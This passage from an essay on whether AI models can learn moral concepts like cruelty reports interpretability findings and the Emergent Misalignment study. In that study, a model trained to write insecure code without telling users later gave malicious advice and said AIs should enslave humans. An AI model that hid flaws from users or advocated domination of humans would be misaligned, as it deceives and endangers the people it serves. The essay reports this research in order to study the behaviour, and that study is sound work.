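| The learner needs few verdicts from the valley and predicts insiders' verdicts almost everywhere | Any capable learner would find the pattern |
| It does well except where people disagree about what justifies suffering | Only the descriptive core is natural |
| It does well with trees but keeps failing with cruelty, however many verdicts it sees | The pattern is visible only to those who can enter into the evaluation |
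| It learns each community's verdicts only after seeing many from that community | The pattern depends on local practice |

The results could be mixed, since the same learner might need few verdicts to recognize sadism but many to recognize excessive punishment. We could repeat the test with consent and fairness. But for consent, the records would have to include what people say to one another, and it would be hard to remove talk about permission without also removing the agreement itself.

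### Having the concept and acting on it

A learner that passed this test might still be cruel, because a model can represent a distinction without using it to reach a verdict, and can reach a verdict without acting on it.

Liga and colleagues found that the output of the ten heads contained information about which of the five standards a phrase involved, but the heads mostly didn't use it to treat moral cases differently. A simple classifier could identify the standard from that output 83% of the time, though it did equally well with ten random heads. The selected heads affected the verdict to about the same extent whichever standard was involved. The researchers also found a direction that made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but adding it didn't strengthen the moral preferences in particular.

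The gap between verdict and action can be much wider. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The examples contained no moral discussion. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class didn't behave this way.

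The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the spread seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant. Similarly, when we see a man torment a dog, we expect him to be unkind to his children. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a feature inside such models that helped control the effect. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The model had apparently learned from human writing that some kinds of bad conduct go together, and training it on one kind made the others more likely.
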